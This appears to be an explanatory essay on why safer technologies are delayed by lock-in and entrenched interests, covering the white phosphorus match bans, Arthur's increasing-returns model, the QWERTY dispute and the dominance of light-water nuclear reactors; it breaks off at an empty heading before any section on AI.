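# Why inertia and entrenched power delay safer technologies, in energy and in AI

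## What a transition to a safer technology is, and why it can stall

In a transition to a safer technology, an industry or country replaces the technology it uses with one that does much the same job with less expected harm, as when unleaded petrol replaced leaded. These transitions often take decades after the safer option goes on sale, and some are never completed. An incumbent is a firm, industry or institution whose income or standing depends on the technology now in use, which gives it a reason to resist the change. Most research on these delays concerns energy, transport and chemicals. Some AI researchers now ask whether today's way of building AI has gained such a lead in money, skills and political influence that a safer design, if there is one, could not displace it.

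### The white phosphorus match

About ninety years passed between the first injuries from white phosphorus matches and bans on them in most of the world. Stockman, in *On the Cause of So-Called Phosphorous Necrosis of the Jaw in Match-Workers*, dates the first phosphorus matches to Vienna in 1833. A doctor there saw nine workers with dying jawbones between 1839 and 1845, and reports from Berlin, Lyons, Manchester and London soon followed. White phosphorus, which old documents also call yellow phosphorus because it yellows in light, gives off poisonous fumes. The disease, which factory workers called "phossy jaw", often began at a bad tooth, and a worker could lose the whole jaw.

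A harmless substitute for white phosphorus was available almost at once. Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, a study for the US Department of Labor, credits the chemist Schrötter with discovering red phosphorus in 1845. Safety matches based on it were on sale in the 1850s. In 1865 a medical notice, *Phosphor-Necrosis*, reported a proposal to outlaw white phosphorus, since red phosphorus would also light. Finland outlawed white phosphorus in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, according to Fischer's history of the disease. White phosphorus matches stayed on sale in Britain and the United States for more than a generation after that.

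Part of the reason was that a safety match lights only on its box, while the white phosphorus match lit on any rough surface. The white phosphorus match also kept better in hot, damp climates, according to *Modern Sociology* (1901), an article in the London journal *The Hospital*, and that mattered to countries that exported matches. The Belgian government had offered £2,000 for a match that would strike anywhere without white phosphorus. French chemists claimed to have one, made with phosphorus sesquisulphide, but in 1901 nobody could yet say how well it would keep. So the delay was half a century if counted from the safety match, or roughly a decade if counted from the sesquisulphide match.

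The price of a box of matches left out the harm that phosphorus did to workers' jaws. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from the price. Match workers were not quite outside the transaction, since the makers paid them wages. In principle, a worker who knows of a danger can hold out for more pay, but many match workers did not know. John Andrews, who investigated American match factories for what became the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1910), met a forewoman who blamed sulphur for the disease and a manager whose firm had worked with phosphorus for five years without suspecting it.

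Britain tried regulation first. From 1891, match makers had to report cases of phossy jaw. *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023) recounts that Bryant and May, the London firm whose women workers had struck in 1888, failed to report 17 cases and paid £25 9s in fines and costs. Devlin attributes the lack of a ban mainly to fear that exports might go to foreign "competitors working under no restriction". Bryant and May, the largest user of yellow phosphorus, then gave it up voluntarily. The firm had once consumed half of all the phosphorus Britain imported. It bought the patent rights to a "safe phosphorus" in 1900, according to the *Chronology of the global match industry*, and stopped using yellow phosphorus at about the same time, according to an MP's speech in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament.

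Other firms kept using white phosphorus. On 26 September 1906, seven European states signed a convention at Berne requiring them to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. They had until the end of 1908 to ratify it and three more years to comply. The Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, confirmed that the British delegates had orders not to sign (Hansard, 1906). He later explained that the government had hoped stricter factory rules would be enough, but had dropped them when it found out what they would cost the trade. In 1907, the question returned to the House of Lords after a worker died at another match manufacturer, Moreland's, and the Earl of Lytton argued that regulation had failed (Hansard, 1907).

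Parliament banned white phosphorus matches once the manufacturers offered to accept a ban. A minister told the Lords that all of them would do so if the law also shut out foreign white phosphorus matches (Hansard, 1908). The *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908* (Irish Statute Book, 1908), passed on 21 December, banned the material in factories from 1 January 1910, let shopkeepers sell the matches until 1911, and banned imports. It also let the Board of Trade force owners of patents on the safe strike-anywhere match to license them. A week later Britain joined the Berne Convention, as the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909) records.

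A few MPs objected. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*, the Earl of Ronaldshay argued that the disease had almost gone, that an import ban would help the makers form a trust and raise prices, and that small grocers could not sell their stock in time. He had a telegram from a grocer in Peterborough with three years' stock. None of these objections was about whether the safe match worked. The grocer's matches are a small example of a sunk cost, money already spent that cannot be recovered by stopping. The House declined to delay the ban until he had sold them.

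The United States took longer. Government agents and Andrews visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories in 1909 and found that 65 per cent of the 3,591 workers, and 95 per cent of the women, were exposed to the fumes. Some makers had claimed that the disease had not been serious for twenty years, but Andrews found records of more than 100 cases "within a very short time". A safe match was ready, and *Annotations* (1910), a note in *The Hospital*, estimated that it would raise costs by no more than 5 per cent. But Andrews wrote that competition was too keen for any single manufacturer to afford even that. *Annotations* (1911), in the same journal, reports that the Diamond Match Company also held the patents, which kept its rivals on the old method until the company gave them up at President Taft's personal appeal.

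By then hardly anyone defended white phosphorus, but the law had still not changed. Moss (1994) explains in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* that no state wanted to act first and lose its factories to other states, and the federal government had no power to regulate production within a state. It could tax, however, so reformers and business leaders together sought a tax high enough to end production of the matches. The US Congress' *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912), approved on 9 April, imposed a tax of two cents per hundred matches. The Act also banned imports from the start of 1913 and exports a year later. The tax provisions took effect in July 1913, with sales by manufacturers exempt until 1915.

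This is a nearly pure case of lock-in, in which users keep a technology because each would be worse off switching alone, even if all would gain from switching together. Here the users were the factories. Path dependence is the broader idea that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. The match is weak evidence for path dependence, because being able to strike a match on any wall was a real advantage. Buyers grew used to this with white phosphorus matches, which came first, but they might have preferred it whichever kind they had met first.

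### Telling the causes of delay apart

A long delay does not prove that anyone obstructed anything. At least six causes could produce one, and they leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute is worse or dearer | Informed buyers with no stake in the old technology still choose it; the delay ends when the gap in price or quality closes | New buyers take the substitute and only existing users stay away |
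| Early leads compound | The leader gets cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it; places that started differently end up with different technologies | A large but temporary push for the rival leaves no lasting change |
| Capital is already spent | Firms run old plant to the end of its life, then buy the new kind | Firms keep building new plant of the old kind |
| Firms have reason to hold back | Companies that could make the substitute leave it on the shelf, and outsiders bring it to market | Incumbents move as fast as outsiders |
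| Incumbents use political power | Rules vary with the industry's influence more than with the cost of changing; firms spend money and favours to stop them | Rules stall where the industry is weak, or where it wants them |
| Evidence is withheld or disputed | Firms know of the harm before the public does; change speeds up after disclosure | The harm was public for decades and nothing moved |

The causes also reinforce one another. An industry that grew large through an early lead, a process the economist Brian Arthur modelled, has more to spend on politicians. The term "carbon lock-in" refers to this kind of interdependence among the plant, firms and institutions around fossil fuels. Good evidence for one cause therefore does not rule out the others.

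For the match, the first row explains much of the delay up to about 1900, because the safety match was worse at something buyers cared about. It explains much less of the later delay, when a safe match that struck anywhere cost a few per cent more to make. Old equipment seems to have been a minor obstacle, since Bryant and May changed over quickly once it had the patent.

Concealment certainly happened, and the £25 fine can't have discouraged it much. But doctors had been publishing cases since the 1840s, so ignorance of the hazard cannot explain sixty years of British inaction. Ignorance of its extent is a more plausible explanation for the delay in the United States, where Congress acted within about three years of the factory visits.

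The remaining explanations are the firms and the politics, and the makers' attitude to a ban helps in judging them. A firm that holds back to protect its profits from the old product should fight a rule that binds everybody, while one that holds back only because its rivals would undercut it should welcome the rule. By 1908 the British makers were plainly of the second kind, and on Moss's account so were nearly all the interested parties in America. The British makers also stood to gain from the new law because it removed foreign competition. In 1907 Britain imported about four million gross of boxes that were not safety matches, probably most of them made with white phosphorus. Ronaldshay's suspicion of the trade was therefore reasonable, even if the patent clause met part of it. The Diamond patents were a different kind of obstacle, because while the company held on to them, one firm's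 private right kept a whole industry on the poisonous method, whatever the other firms wanted.

### Momentum and regimes

Historians and sociologists describe the same resistance to change at the scale of whole systems. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called it technological momentum. He argued that the people and politics around a young system shape it. As the system grows, it accumulates machines, along with companies, careers, training and laws built around those machines, and in time it shapes its surroundings more than they shape it. Hughes thought changing course was still possible but became harder as the system aged. Frank Geels, a Dutch scholar of innovation, describes transitions using three levels. New technologies begin in a niche, a sheltered market where they can survive while they are still poor or expensive. The established regime consists of the dominant technology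 and the firms, rules, skills and habits that fit it. The wider landscape, which includes wars, prices and public attitudes, surrounds both and is outside the industry's control. A niche technology breaks through when pressure from the landscape unsettles the regime and the technology is ready to replace the dominant one.

The history of the match fits Geels's scheme well enough, with the Berne movement for labour protection as the landscape pressure. Most histories do, however, so the scheme helps organize a story but does little to rule out explanations. Critics also complained that the early versions largely left out power, and in 2014 Geels added the active resistance of incumbents. Neither account can show by itself whether a particular delay happened because the substitute was poor or because lobbying was effective.

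### Why "safer" is a judgement

Whether a substitute is safer depends on what it replaces. The gain from banning white phosphorus was enormous compared with the factories of the 1840s, but it looked small compared with the British factories of 1908. Ten firms still used the material then, and they had reported five cases in five years, all at one firm, according to Gladstone's figures in Hansard (1908). Bryant and May's 17 missing cases are a reason not to rely too heavily on reported figures. A mechanised works in Liverpool also used white phosphorus and had no cases, according to *Modern Sociology*. One could therefore argue for improving factories instead of replacing white phosphorus, and several governments did. Ward's history contains evidence against their position. Sweden had regulated its match factories closely since 1870, down to the washing of the floors, and still recorded 27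 cases among about 1,100 phosphorus-match workers in 1901–1905.

Whether a technology is safer also depends on which harms one counts. Red phosphorus is made from white phosphorus, so workers earlier in the safe match's supply chain still handled the poison. Ward cites 11 cases between 1915 and 1918 at the one British factory that manufactured phosphorus, and reports two in the department that turned white phosphorus into red. Another worker fell ill in 1919 after drying sesquisulphide, the compound that had made the safe match possible. A count that covered only match factories would have missed these cases. They are few compared with the toll of the old match factories and do not overturn the case for the ban.

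A transition to a safer technology also depends on whose harm matters to the people who write the rules. In March 1908, Gladstone told the Commons that Norway and Sweden had banned the sale of white phosphorus matches at home but still let their factories make them for export (Hansard, 1908). The bans protected Scandinavian shoppers but left the workers who made matches for export exposed to the phosphorus. Sweden did not extend its law to manufacture until 1920.

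## How an early lead becomes hard to overturn

Many technologies become more attractive as more people use them, an effect economists call increasing returns. A smoker in 1900, by contrast, gained nothing when other people bought the same kind of match. Increasing returns can make a small early lead permanent, sometimes for the worse of two options, though economists disagree about how often that happens.

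### Where increasing returns come from

An early lead can grow through experience, because engineers discover a design's faults by building and running it, then fix them in the next version. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once real planes had flown. Scale also helps, because a railway with high fixed costs can carry each ton more cheaply when it has more freight. Compatibility matters where users have to connect with one another. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains that a railway gains from using a particular track gauge when its neighbours use it too. Skills have a similar effect, since people learn the tools employers own, which gives employers a reason to keep buying them. A common technology is also less risky for buyers and lenders because it has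 a track record.

Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive once engineers have dammed the best sites. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market for similar reasons, though he and others later treated light-water nuclear reactors as a case of lock-in.

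### Arthur's model

In the best-known version of Arthur's model, published in 1989, two technologies, A and B, compete under increasing returns. People replace worn-out machines one at a time, and each must choose A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose the values are these:

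| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 for each past adoption of A | 8 + 0.1 for each past adoption of B |
| Adopter who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 for each past adoption of A | 10 + 0.1 for each past adoption of B |

At first everyone takes their favourite, so the gap between A and B moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. If A pulls ahead, someone who prefers B gives up 2 by taking A but gains 0.1 for every adoption by which A leads. At a lead of 20 the gain equals the loss, and we can assume that an undecided person sticks with their favourite. Once the lead reaches 21, even people who prefer B take A, so every new arrival adds to the lead. The same happens in reverse if B gets 21 ahead.

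Technology A or B locks in when it leads the other by 21 adoptions. From a level start, each wins half the time, and lock-in takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average. If A starts 10 ahead, it needs a net gain of 11 to lock in, while B needs a net gain of 31. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* points out that this is the gambler's ruin problem. A's chance of winning is B's distance from lock-in divided by the sum of the two distances, which is 31/42, or about 74 per cent. The head start might come from something as small as a well-timed lobbying effort.

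The longer a government waits, the more it costs to reverse the result. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of just over 0.1 is enough to get a person who prefers B to choose it. When A leads by 100, it takes more than 8. Even then, people who prefer A keep choosing it, so the lead stays the same on average. Winning them over too would take more than 12 each. A government that paid each arrival just enough to choose B would spend about 484 to reduce the lead from 100 to 20. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) therefore concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change a locked-in path. In his earlier paper, he wrote that a subsidy large enough to work would drive out the other technology, so a government that wants to keep both alive has very little margin for error.

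So far neither result is a mistake, since equal numbers of people prefer each technology. But suppose each adoption of A does 5 units of harm to outsiders and each adoption of B does none. The table would be the same whether the harm were 5 or 500, because adopters do not bear it. A still wins half the time from a level start and 74 per cent of the time with a head start of 10.

A tax of 5 on A would fix this if it came at the start. Even the people who like A best would then value it at 5 and B at 8, so everyone would choose B. Once A has a lead of 100, the same tax changes nobody's choice. Even people who like B best would gain 8 more from A than from B before the tax, and still 3 more after it.

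To keep the model simple, Arthur left out several things that could weaken lock-in. In the model, adopters can't delay their choice and no one owns either technology. In reality, the owner of B might sell it at a loss to gain users, and large buyers might agree to switch together. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share the market if their improvement levels off. Expectations can strengthen lock-in, however, because people who think A will win have one more reason to choose it.

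### Learning by trying

A second model, the multi-armed bandit, gives a different reason why the better technology can lose. The name comes from slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds learns only about the machine he plays. A planner choosing between technologies has the same problem, even if she cares about everyone's welfare and reasons without error.

Suppose someone builds one plant a year. She knows the old design works half the time. The new design works either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, and she thinks both are equally likely. Its expected success rate is therefore also 50 per cent, but it is worth trying because it might turn out to be much better. Then the first plant built to the new design fails. The chance that the design works 80 per cent of the time drops from one half to one fifth, and its expected success rate drops to 32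 per cent.

Her best choice depends on how much she values the future. If each year counts for 80 per cent as much as the year before, she should give up on the new design as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. She never comes back to it, because running the old design teaches her nothing about the new one. If the new design is in fact better, she still abandons it a quarter of the time. A more patient planner, for whom each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the last, waits until failures outnumber successes by two and abandons the better design only one time in sixteen.

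Separate buyers would do worse than the planner. A buyer who tries a doubtful design bears the whole cost of a failure, while everyone else learns from it for free. But this kind of lock-in is easier to undo than Arthur's, because good news about the abandoned option is enough to bring buyers back. In Arthur's model, adopters already know what both options are worth and still choose the leader.

### The QWERTY dispute

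The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop the metal typebars from clashing, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals were already selling machines without typebars, some with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

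Typing teachers then developed touch typing on Remington's layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines that had no typebars to jam also began to offer QWERTY.

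August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival layout in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. He argued that employers still had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 with *The Fable of the Keys*. They reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies, found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout is better, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. By then the keyboard had become a stock example in arguments about much larger questions. *Typing Errors*, published in *Reason* magazine in 1996, criticized a *Harvard Law Review* article that used QWERTY to argue for "survival of the luckiest".

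More recent work also casts doubt on the idea that the layout was an accident. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) describes a test using the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. An early Remington was most likely to jam when a word contained two consecutive letters whose typebars hung side by side. In Twain's book, this would happen 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. Not everyone agrees that jamming was the reason for the design. *QWERTY forever*, a post on the blog Language Log, reports a 2011 study by Koichi and Motoko Yasuoka of Kyoto University, who traced the layout to the needs of telegraph operators.

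I think the weaker part of David's case is its reliance on a clearly better keyboard, because the evidence for one is poor. The count of typebar clashes doesn't undermine his complaint that QWERTY outlived the problem of jamming, even if QWERTY was an excellent solution to it.

Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, history determines which option is chosen but nothing is lost, as when a country happens to drive on the left. In the second, people choose sensibly based on what they know, then regret it when something better turns up. In the third, the only one that is an error someone could have corrected, people fail to reach a better outcome that was feasible and that they could have known about.

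This test is hard to pass. *QWERTY in the Long Run* (2009), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, argues that the Dvorak layout fails it because Dvorak invented the layout long after QWERTY had won. David's defenders might do better with the Ideal keyboard, which was on sale early enough, but they would have to show that it was faster than QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis expected third-degree cases to be rare in private markets. If users are losing a lot by staying with a bad technology, somebody can make money by helping them switch. The owner of a better technology can lend machines, pay for training or offer discounts until enough people have moved. This argument works well for keyboards, because the typist's employer benefits from faster typing. It is much weaker for safer technologies, because the people who would be spared harm are often not customers, and no seller can charge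 them for that benefit.

### Lock-in in the laboratory

There are few clean historical cases of lock-in, so some economists have tried to create it among volunteers. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested whether a head start could keep people on a worse platform. A platform here is a marketplace whose value depends on who else uses it. They put 80 participants into markets of four, with two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. Players earned more when more of the other type joined their platform.

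Each market ran for 15 rounds. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five rounds, and players could choose between the two for the last ten. In one version, everyone earned 7 a round if all four players stayed on the worse platform and 9 if all four moved to the better one. A player who moved alone earned 1, which was a strong reason to stay put. Yet according to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, every market ended up on a single platform, and it was never the worse one. Even when the better platform arrived late and cost more to join, it had 90 per cent of the players after four rounds. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

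Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, got similar results when platforms differed mainly in quality. But Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, found that the result was fragile. They ran the experiment with 108 Norwegian students and got almost the same outcome with the original payoffs. They then raised one payoff, so that a player who had both players of the other type to himself on the worse platform received 24 instead of 13, before a joining fee of 5. According to standard theory, this change should have made no difference, because the player's rival would do better by joining him and he would not keep the higher payoff. But the better platform's share stayed below 30 per cent in the last ten rounds.

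Heggedal and Helland also found that a head start mattered. With the changed payoffs, players were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had opened first. With the original payoffs the gap was 9 points, though that estimate is less certain. Still, the markets with the changed payoffs did not lock in to the worse platform, and Heggedal and Helland say that these were not "QWERTY" outcomes. In the final set of rounds, 27 per cent of players in these markets changed their choice from one round to the next, compared with 4 per cent under the original payoffs.

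I think these experiments are decent evidence that a small group can escape a bad platform when moving is easy. But four players who choose again every round, with no machines to scrap or skills to relearn, are very different from an industry. The better platform was also always better for the players themselves, so none of the experiments tested whether people would move for the sake of outsiders.

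### When a lock-in is harmful

Anyone who calls a lock-in harmful first has to show that the alternative is better, counting the harm to outsiders. This is hard when only one of the two technologies has had decades of development. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have beaten petrol cars with equal investment, and cited a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam engine could match an ordinary car's weight and fuel cost. That is an engineering estimate, since the steam cars that a century of investment would have produced were never built. Claims for untried reactors and AI designs have the same problem. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) is an extreme example, arguing that science as a whole is stuck with inferior theories. Part of its evidence is that turbulence remains hard to explain with the usual equations, but the difficulty may lie in turbulence itself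 rather than in the equations.

The advocate also has to show that people stay with the established technology because of its early lead, and that newcomers would choose the new one if both were equally widespread.

Switching technologies can also lose more than it gains. In the earlier example, A is 100 adoptions ahead and each adoption of it does 5 of harm. If both technologies keep improving with use at the same rate forever, a switch to B would leave every future adopter 100 adoptions behind where A would have been. Each would lose 10, twice the harm avoided. So society should now stay with A, even though it would have been better off starting with B.

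The answer changes if improvement stops after 100 adoptions. Suppose A has reached that point and nobody has used B yet. The first 100 people to adopt B would lose about 505 between them and spare outsiders 500. After that, B is as good as A, and every further adoption spares outsiders 5 without making the average adopter worse off. The switch is clearly worth making, but nobody will start it, even with a tax on A equal to the full harm. If people can know all this at the time, this is an error of the third degree, and the remedy is to help the first users of B.

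An advocate who can show that the old technology does harm, but can't show a better alternative, may still have a good case for taxing or regulating it. That case doesn't depend on anyone being locked in.

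## Nuclear power: the design that won and the transition that stalled

Nuclear power is the best-known case of lock-in that affects safety. In the 1950s and 1960s, most reactor builders settled on one design, largely because it had an early lead, though some engineers consider it less safe than its rivals. Later, many countries stopped ordering reactors of any kind and kept burning coal, which kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. The design's early lead does little to explain why they made that choice.

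### Three kinds of reactor

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms, but most move too fast to do this well. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. They also need a coolant to carry the heat away, usually to make steam for a turbine.

| | Light water | Heavy water | Gas-graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
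| Moderator | Ordinary water | Heavy water | Graphite |
| Coolant | Ordinary water | Usually heavy water | Carbon dioxide gas |
| Fuel | Enriched uranium | Natural uranium | Natural uranium at first, later slightly enriched |
| Main early developer | United States | Canada | Britain and France |

Heavy water contains deuterium, a rarer and heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water and graphite both absorb few neutrons, so reactors that use either as a moderator can run on natural uranium, which contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Ordinary water absorbs more neutrons, so light-water reactors need fuel enriched to a few per cent uranium-235.

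The light-water reactor won by a wide margin. Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues counted 212 of them among the 277 power reactors operating in 1983 in *The Second Nuclear Era* (1984).

### How light water got ahead

The economist Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced this dominance to the US Navy. A nuclear submarine can stay under water for months because its reactor, unlike a diesel engine, needs no air. In 1946 the Navy sent Hyman Rickover and other officers to Oak Ridge, the government laboratory in Tennessee, to learn about reactors. According to *Alvin Weinberg’s liquid fuel reactors*, a post on the blog Atomic Insights, Rickover first favoured liquid sodium as a coolant, but the physicist Alvin Weinberg persuaded the Navy that pressurized water would suit a submarine better. Weinberg later wrote that the pressurized-water reactor won because it was "compact and simple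 and lent itself to naval propulsion", and that it was neither cheap nor inherently safer than others.

The Navy tried sodium cooling in its second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, but the system was unreliable and the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. According to Cowan, the rivalry that followed made speed a priority, and the Navy's reactor was the closest to working. In 1953 the government cancelled a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and Rickover's team turned the project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear work, had wanted to do more research first. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Its two main reactor firms, Westinghouse and General Electric, had also built or begun eight power reactors.

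American aid brought the light-water reactor to Europe. France hoped that Euratom, a joint nuclear body set up by six European countries, would spread the French gas-graphite reactor. But the United States offered Euratom financial help and subsidised enriched uranium. The subsidies applied only to reactor types tested in the United States, which in practice meant light-water reactors.

In the United States, Westinghouse and General Electric sold "turnkey" plants at a price fixed before construction and bore any unforeseen costs themselves. The best known was Oyster Creek in New Jersey, announced in 1963. General Electric promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent less than the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated a year earlier. The firms lost money on these contracts, but utilities ordered 13 plants between 1962 and 1965. Selling at a loss, which Arthur's model leaves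 out, widened light-water reactors' existing lead.

Buyers relied more on forecasts than on experience. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. Cowan also describes how American utilities were encouraged by Europe's interest in light water, and Europeans by the American orders.

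France gave up its own gas-graphite design in 1969 and switched to light-water reactors. Britain took longer. It chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor in 1965, switched to a heavy-water design in 1974, dropped that in 1978, and later built a single light-water station, Sizewell B.

Cowan also gives evidence that experience made reactors cheaper and easier to run. He cites one estimate that capital cost fell by about 10 per cent each time a firm doubled the number of plants it had built. Another, by Martin Zimmerman, is that a firm's first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent and its second by a further 4 per cent. At Pickering, a heavy-water station in Ontario, starting up the first four reactors took 91, 53, 18 and 12 days. Pickering shows that heavy-water reactors also benefited from experience, but light water had the advantage because many more firms were gaining experience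 with it.

### Did a safer design lose?

Park (2012), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, argues most bluntly that path dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. Cowan's own comparison suggests three differences.

Light-water reactors have a high power density, which means their small cores produce much more heat per litre than gas-graphite cores. This was useful in a submarine, but it leaves little time to respond in an accident. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and Weinberg and colleagues calculated that if a large pressurized-water reactor lost its cooling, its water would warm by about 30°C a minute.

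The second difference is the size of the heat sink, the material available to absorb heat. Tonnes of graphite can absorb a lot of heat before the fuel is damaged. In a Canadian heavy-water reactor, the fuel channels run through a tank of cool moderator, which can also absorb heat.

A light-water reactor keeps its whole core under pressure in one thick steel vessel, and a sudden rupture of that vessel would be catastrophic. The Canadian design uses hundreds of narrow pressure tubes, so one tube can burst without emptying the core.

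There are also safety arguments for the light-water reactor. Ordinary water is both its coolant and its moderator, so the chain reaction normally weakens if the water boils away. In a reactor with a separate moderator, losing coolant can strengthen the reaction. The Chernobyl reactor had a graphite moderator and water-cooled pressure tubes, and its power rose when the water boiled, which was a major reason for the explosion in 1986. Using graphite or pressure tubes doesn't make a reactor safe unless the rest of the design is right too.

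Cowan reports that many experts considered light water inferior, but he says that nobody can prove it. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have produced the greatest net benefit had it survived, and light water's rivals never received as much development. People at the time had no clearly better option either. American studies from 1954 that Cowan cites estimated the cost of electricity from two light-water designs at 6.4 and 6.8 thousandths of a dollar per kilowatt-hour, and from a fast breeder, a reactor that makes new fuel as it runs, at 6.5. The estimate for the most expensive design, cooled by sodium and moderated by graphite, was 10.3, but according to the summary even this gap might be within the margin of error. On Liebowitz and Margolis's scale, this looks like first- or second-degree path dependence, and the case for third-degree is weak.

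Britain gave a rival design a serious chance, with discouraging results. Work on the first large advanced gas-cooled reactor, Dungeness B, began in 1965, but it sent no power to the grid until 1983. Several competing consortia built the early stations to different designs, so lessons from one were of limited use at the next. Cowan adds that by the mid-1980s the type was outperforming others in reliability, but Dungeness B itself stopped generating in 2018 with technical problems and never restarted. The bad construction record weakens the claim that gas-graphite reactors would have flourished if light water had not become established first, though it does not show that the design is unsafe.

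### Safer reactors on paper and in operation

Five years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Weinberg and colleagues proposed starting over with "inherently safe" reactors. These would rely on physics for safety, rather than on pumps, valves and operators responding correctly within minutes, as light-water reactors did. The group favoured PIUS, a design from the Swedish firm ASEA-ATOM that places the core in a large pool of water containing boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. If normal circulation failed, the pool water would flow in without pumps, stop the chain reaction and cool the fuel. Nobody had identified a sequence of events that would melt the core. Weinberg and colleagues wanted a prototype of about 100 megawatts, costing around $500 million, but PIUS was never built.

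Their argument is often quoted against light water, but it supports a narrower claim. They thought existing reactors already posed a low risk to the public, and that the chance of a core melting had fallen three- to sixfold since Three Mile Island. They wanted a new design partly because every improvement to the old one made it more complex and expensive. PIUS is itself a pressurized-water reactor, so commitment to ordinary water did not rule out a much safer machine, and the problem was getting anyone to pay for the first one.

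The New Republic's *Safe Nuclear Power and the Coalition Against It* went further, describing the newer designs as substantially cheaper and more reliable than existing reactors, although no utility had run one commercially.

Lyman (2021), in *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better*, a review for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He examined three families of reactor that do without water as a coolant:

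- **Sodium-cooled fast reactors** have no moderator. Sodium burns on contact with air or water, and if it boils, the reactor's power typically rises.
- **High-temperature gas-cooled reactors** use helium and tiny coated fuel particles that hold in radioactive material up to about 1,600°C. Above that temperature the releases speed up, and one fuel test in Idaho had to end early because the particles were leaking too much. Designers have also left out the leak-tight containment building that light-water plants have.
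- **Molten-salt reactors** dissolve the fuel in hot liquid salt. They cannot melt down in the usual sense, but the salt is corrosive, a loss of cooling could wreck the reactor in minutes, and radioactive gases come off continuously during normal running.

Lyman found little evidence that any of these would be significantly safer than today's light-water reactors. He relied mainly on qualitative judgement because the new designs have too little operating history for rigorous risk studies, which is the difficulty the bandit model describes. The same missing data would be needed to show that the designs are no safer. Lyman's three families also leave out the Canadian heavy-water reactor, the best-tested of the rival designs Cowan considered.

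He had good grounds for what he said about schedules. In 2021, developers expected Oklo's small Aurora reactor in the early 2020s, and TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium and X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100 between 2025 and 2027. The US regulator rejected Oklo's first application in 2022. As of 2026, none of the three is selling power, and TerraPower is still building Natrium in Wyoming, with completion planned for around 2030. Russia has had more success with sodium-cooled reactors and runs two on its grid.

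The most useful new evidence comes from China, where a plant with two small helium-cooled reactors entered commercial operation in December 2023. Earlier that year, engineers cut off the cooling to each full-size reactor while it was running, and both cooled down without emergency systems or action by the operators. These tests support the claim that such a reactor can survive a loss of cooling, but they do not address Lyman's worries about air or water leaking in, or about making billions of fuel particles to a consistent standard. Each reactor produces only around a tenth as much power as a large light-water reactor, and its small size is part of why it is easy to cool.

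### Why countries stopped building

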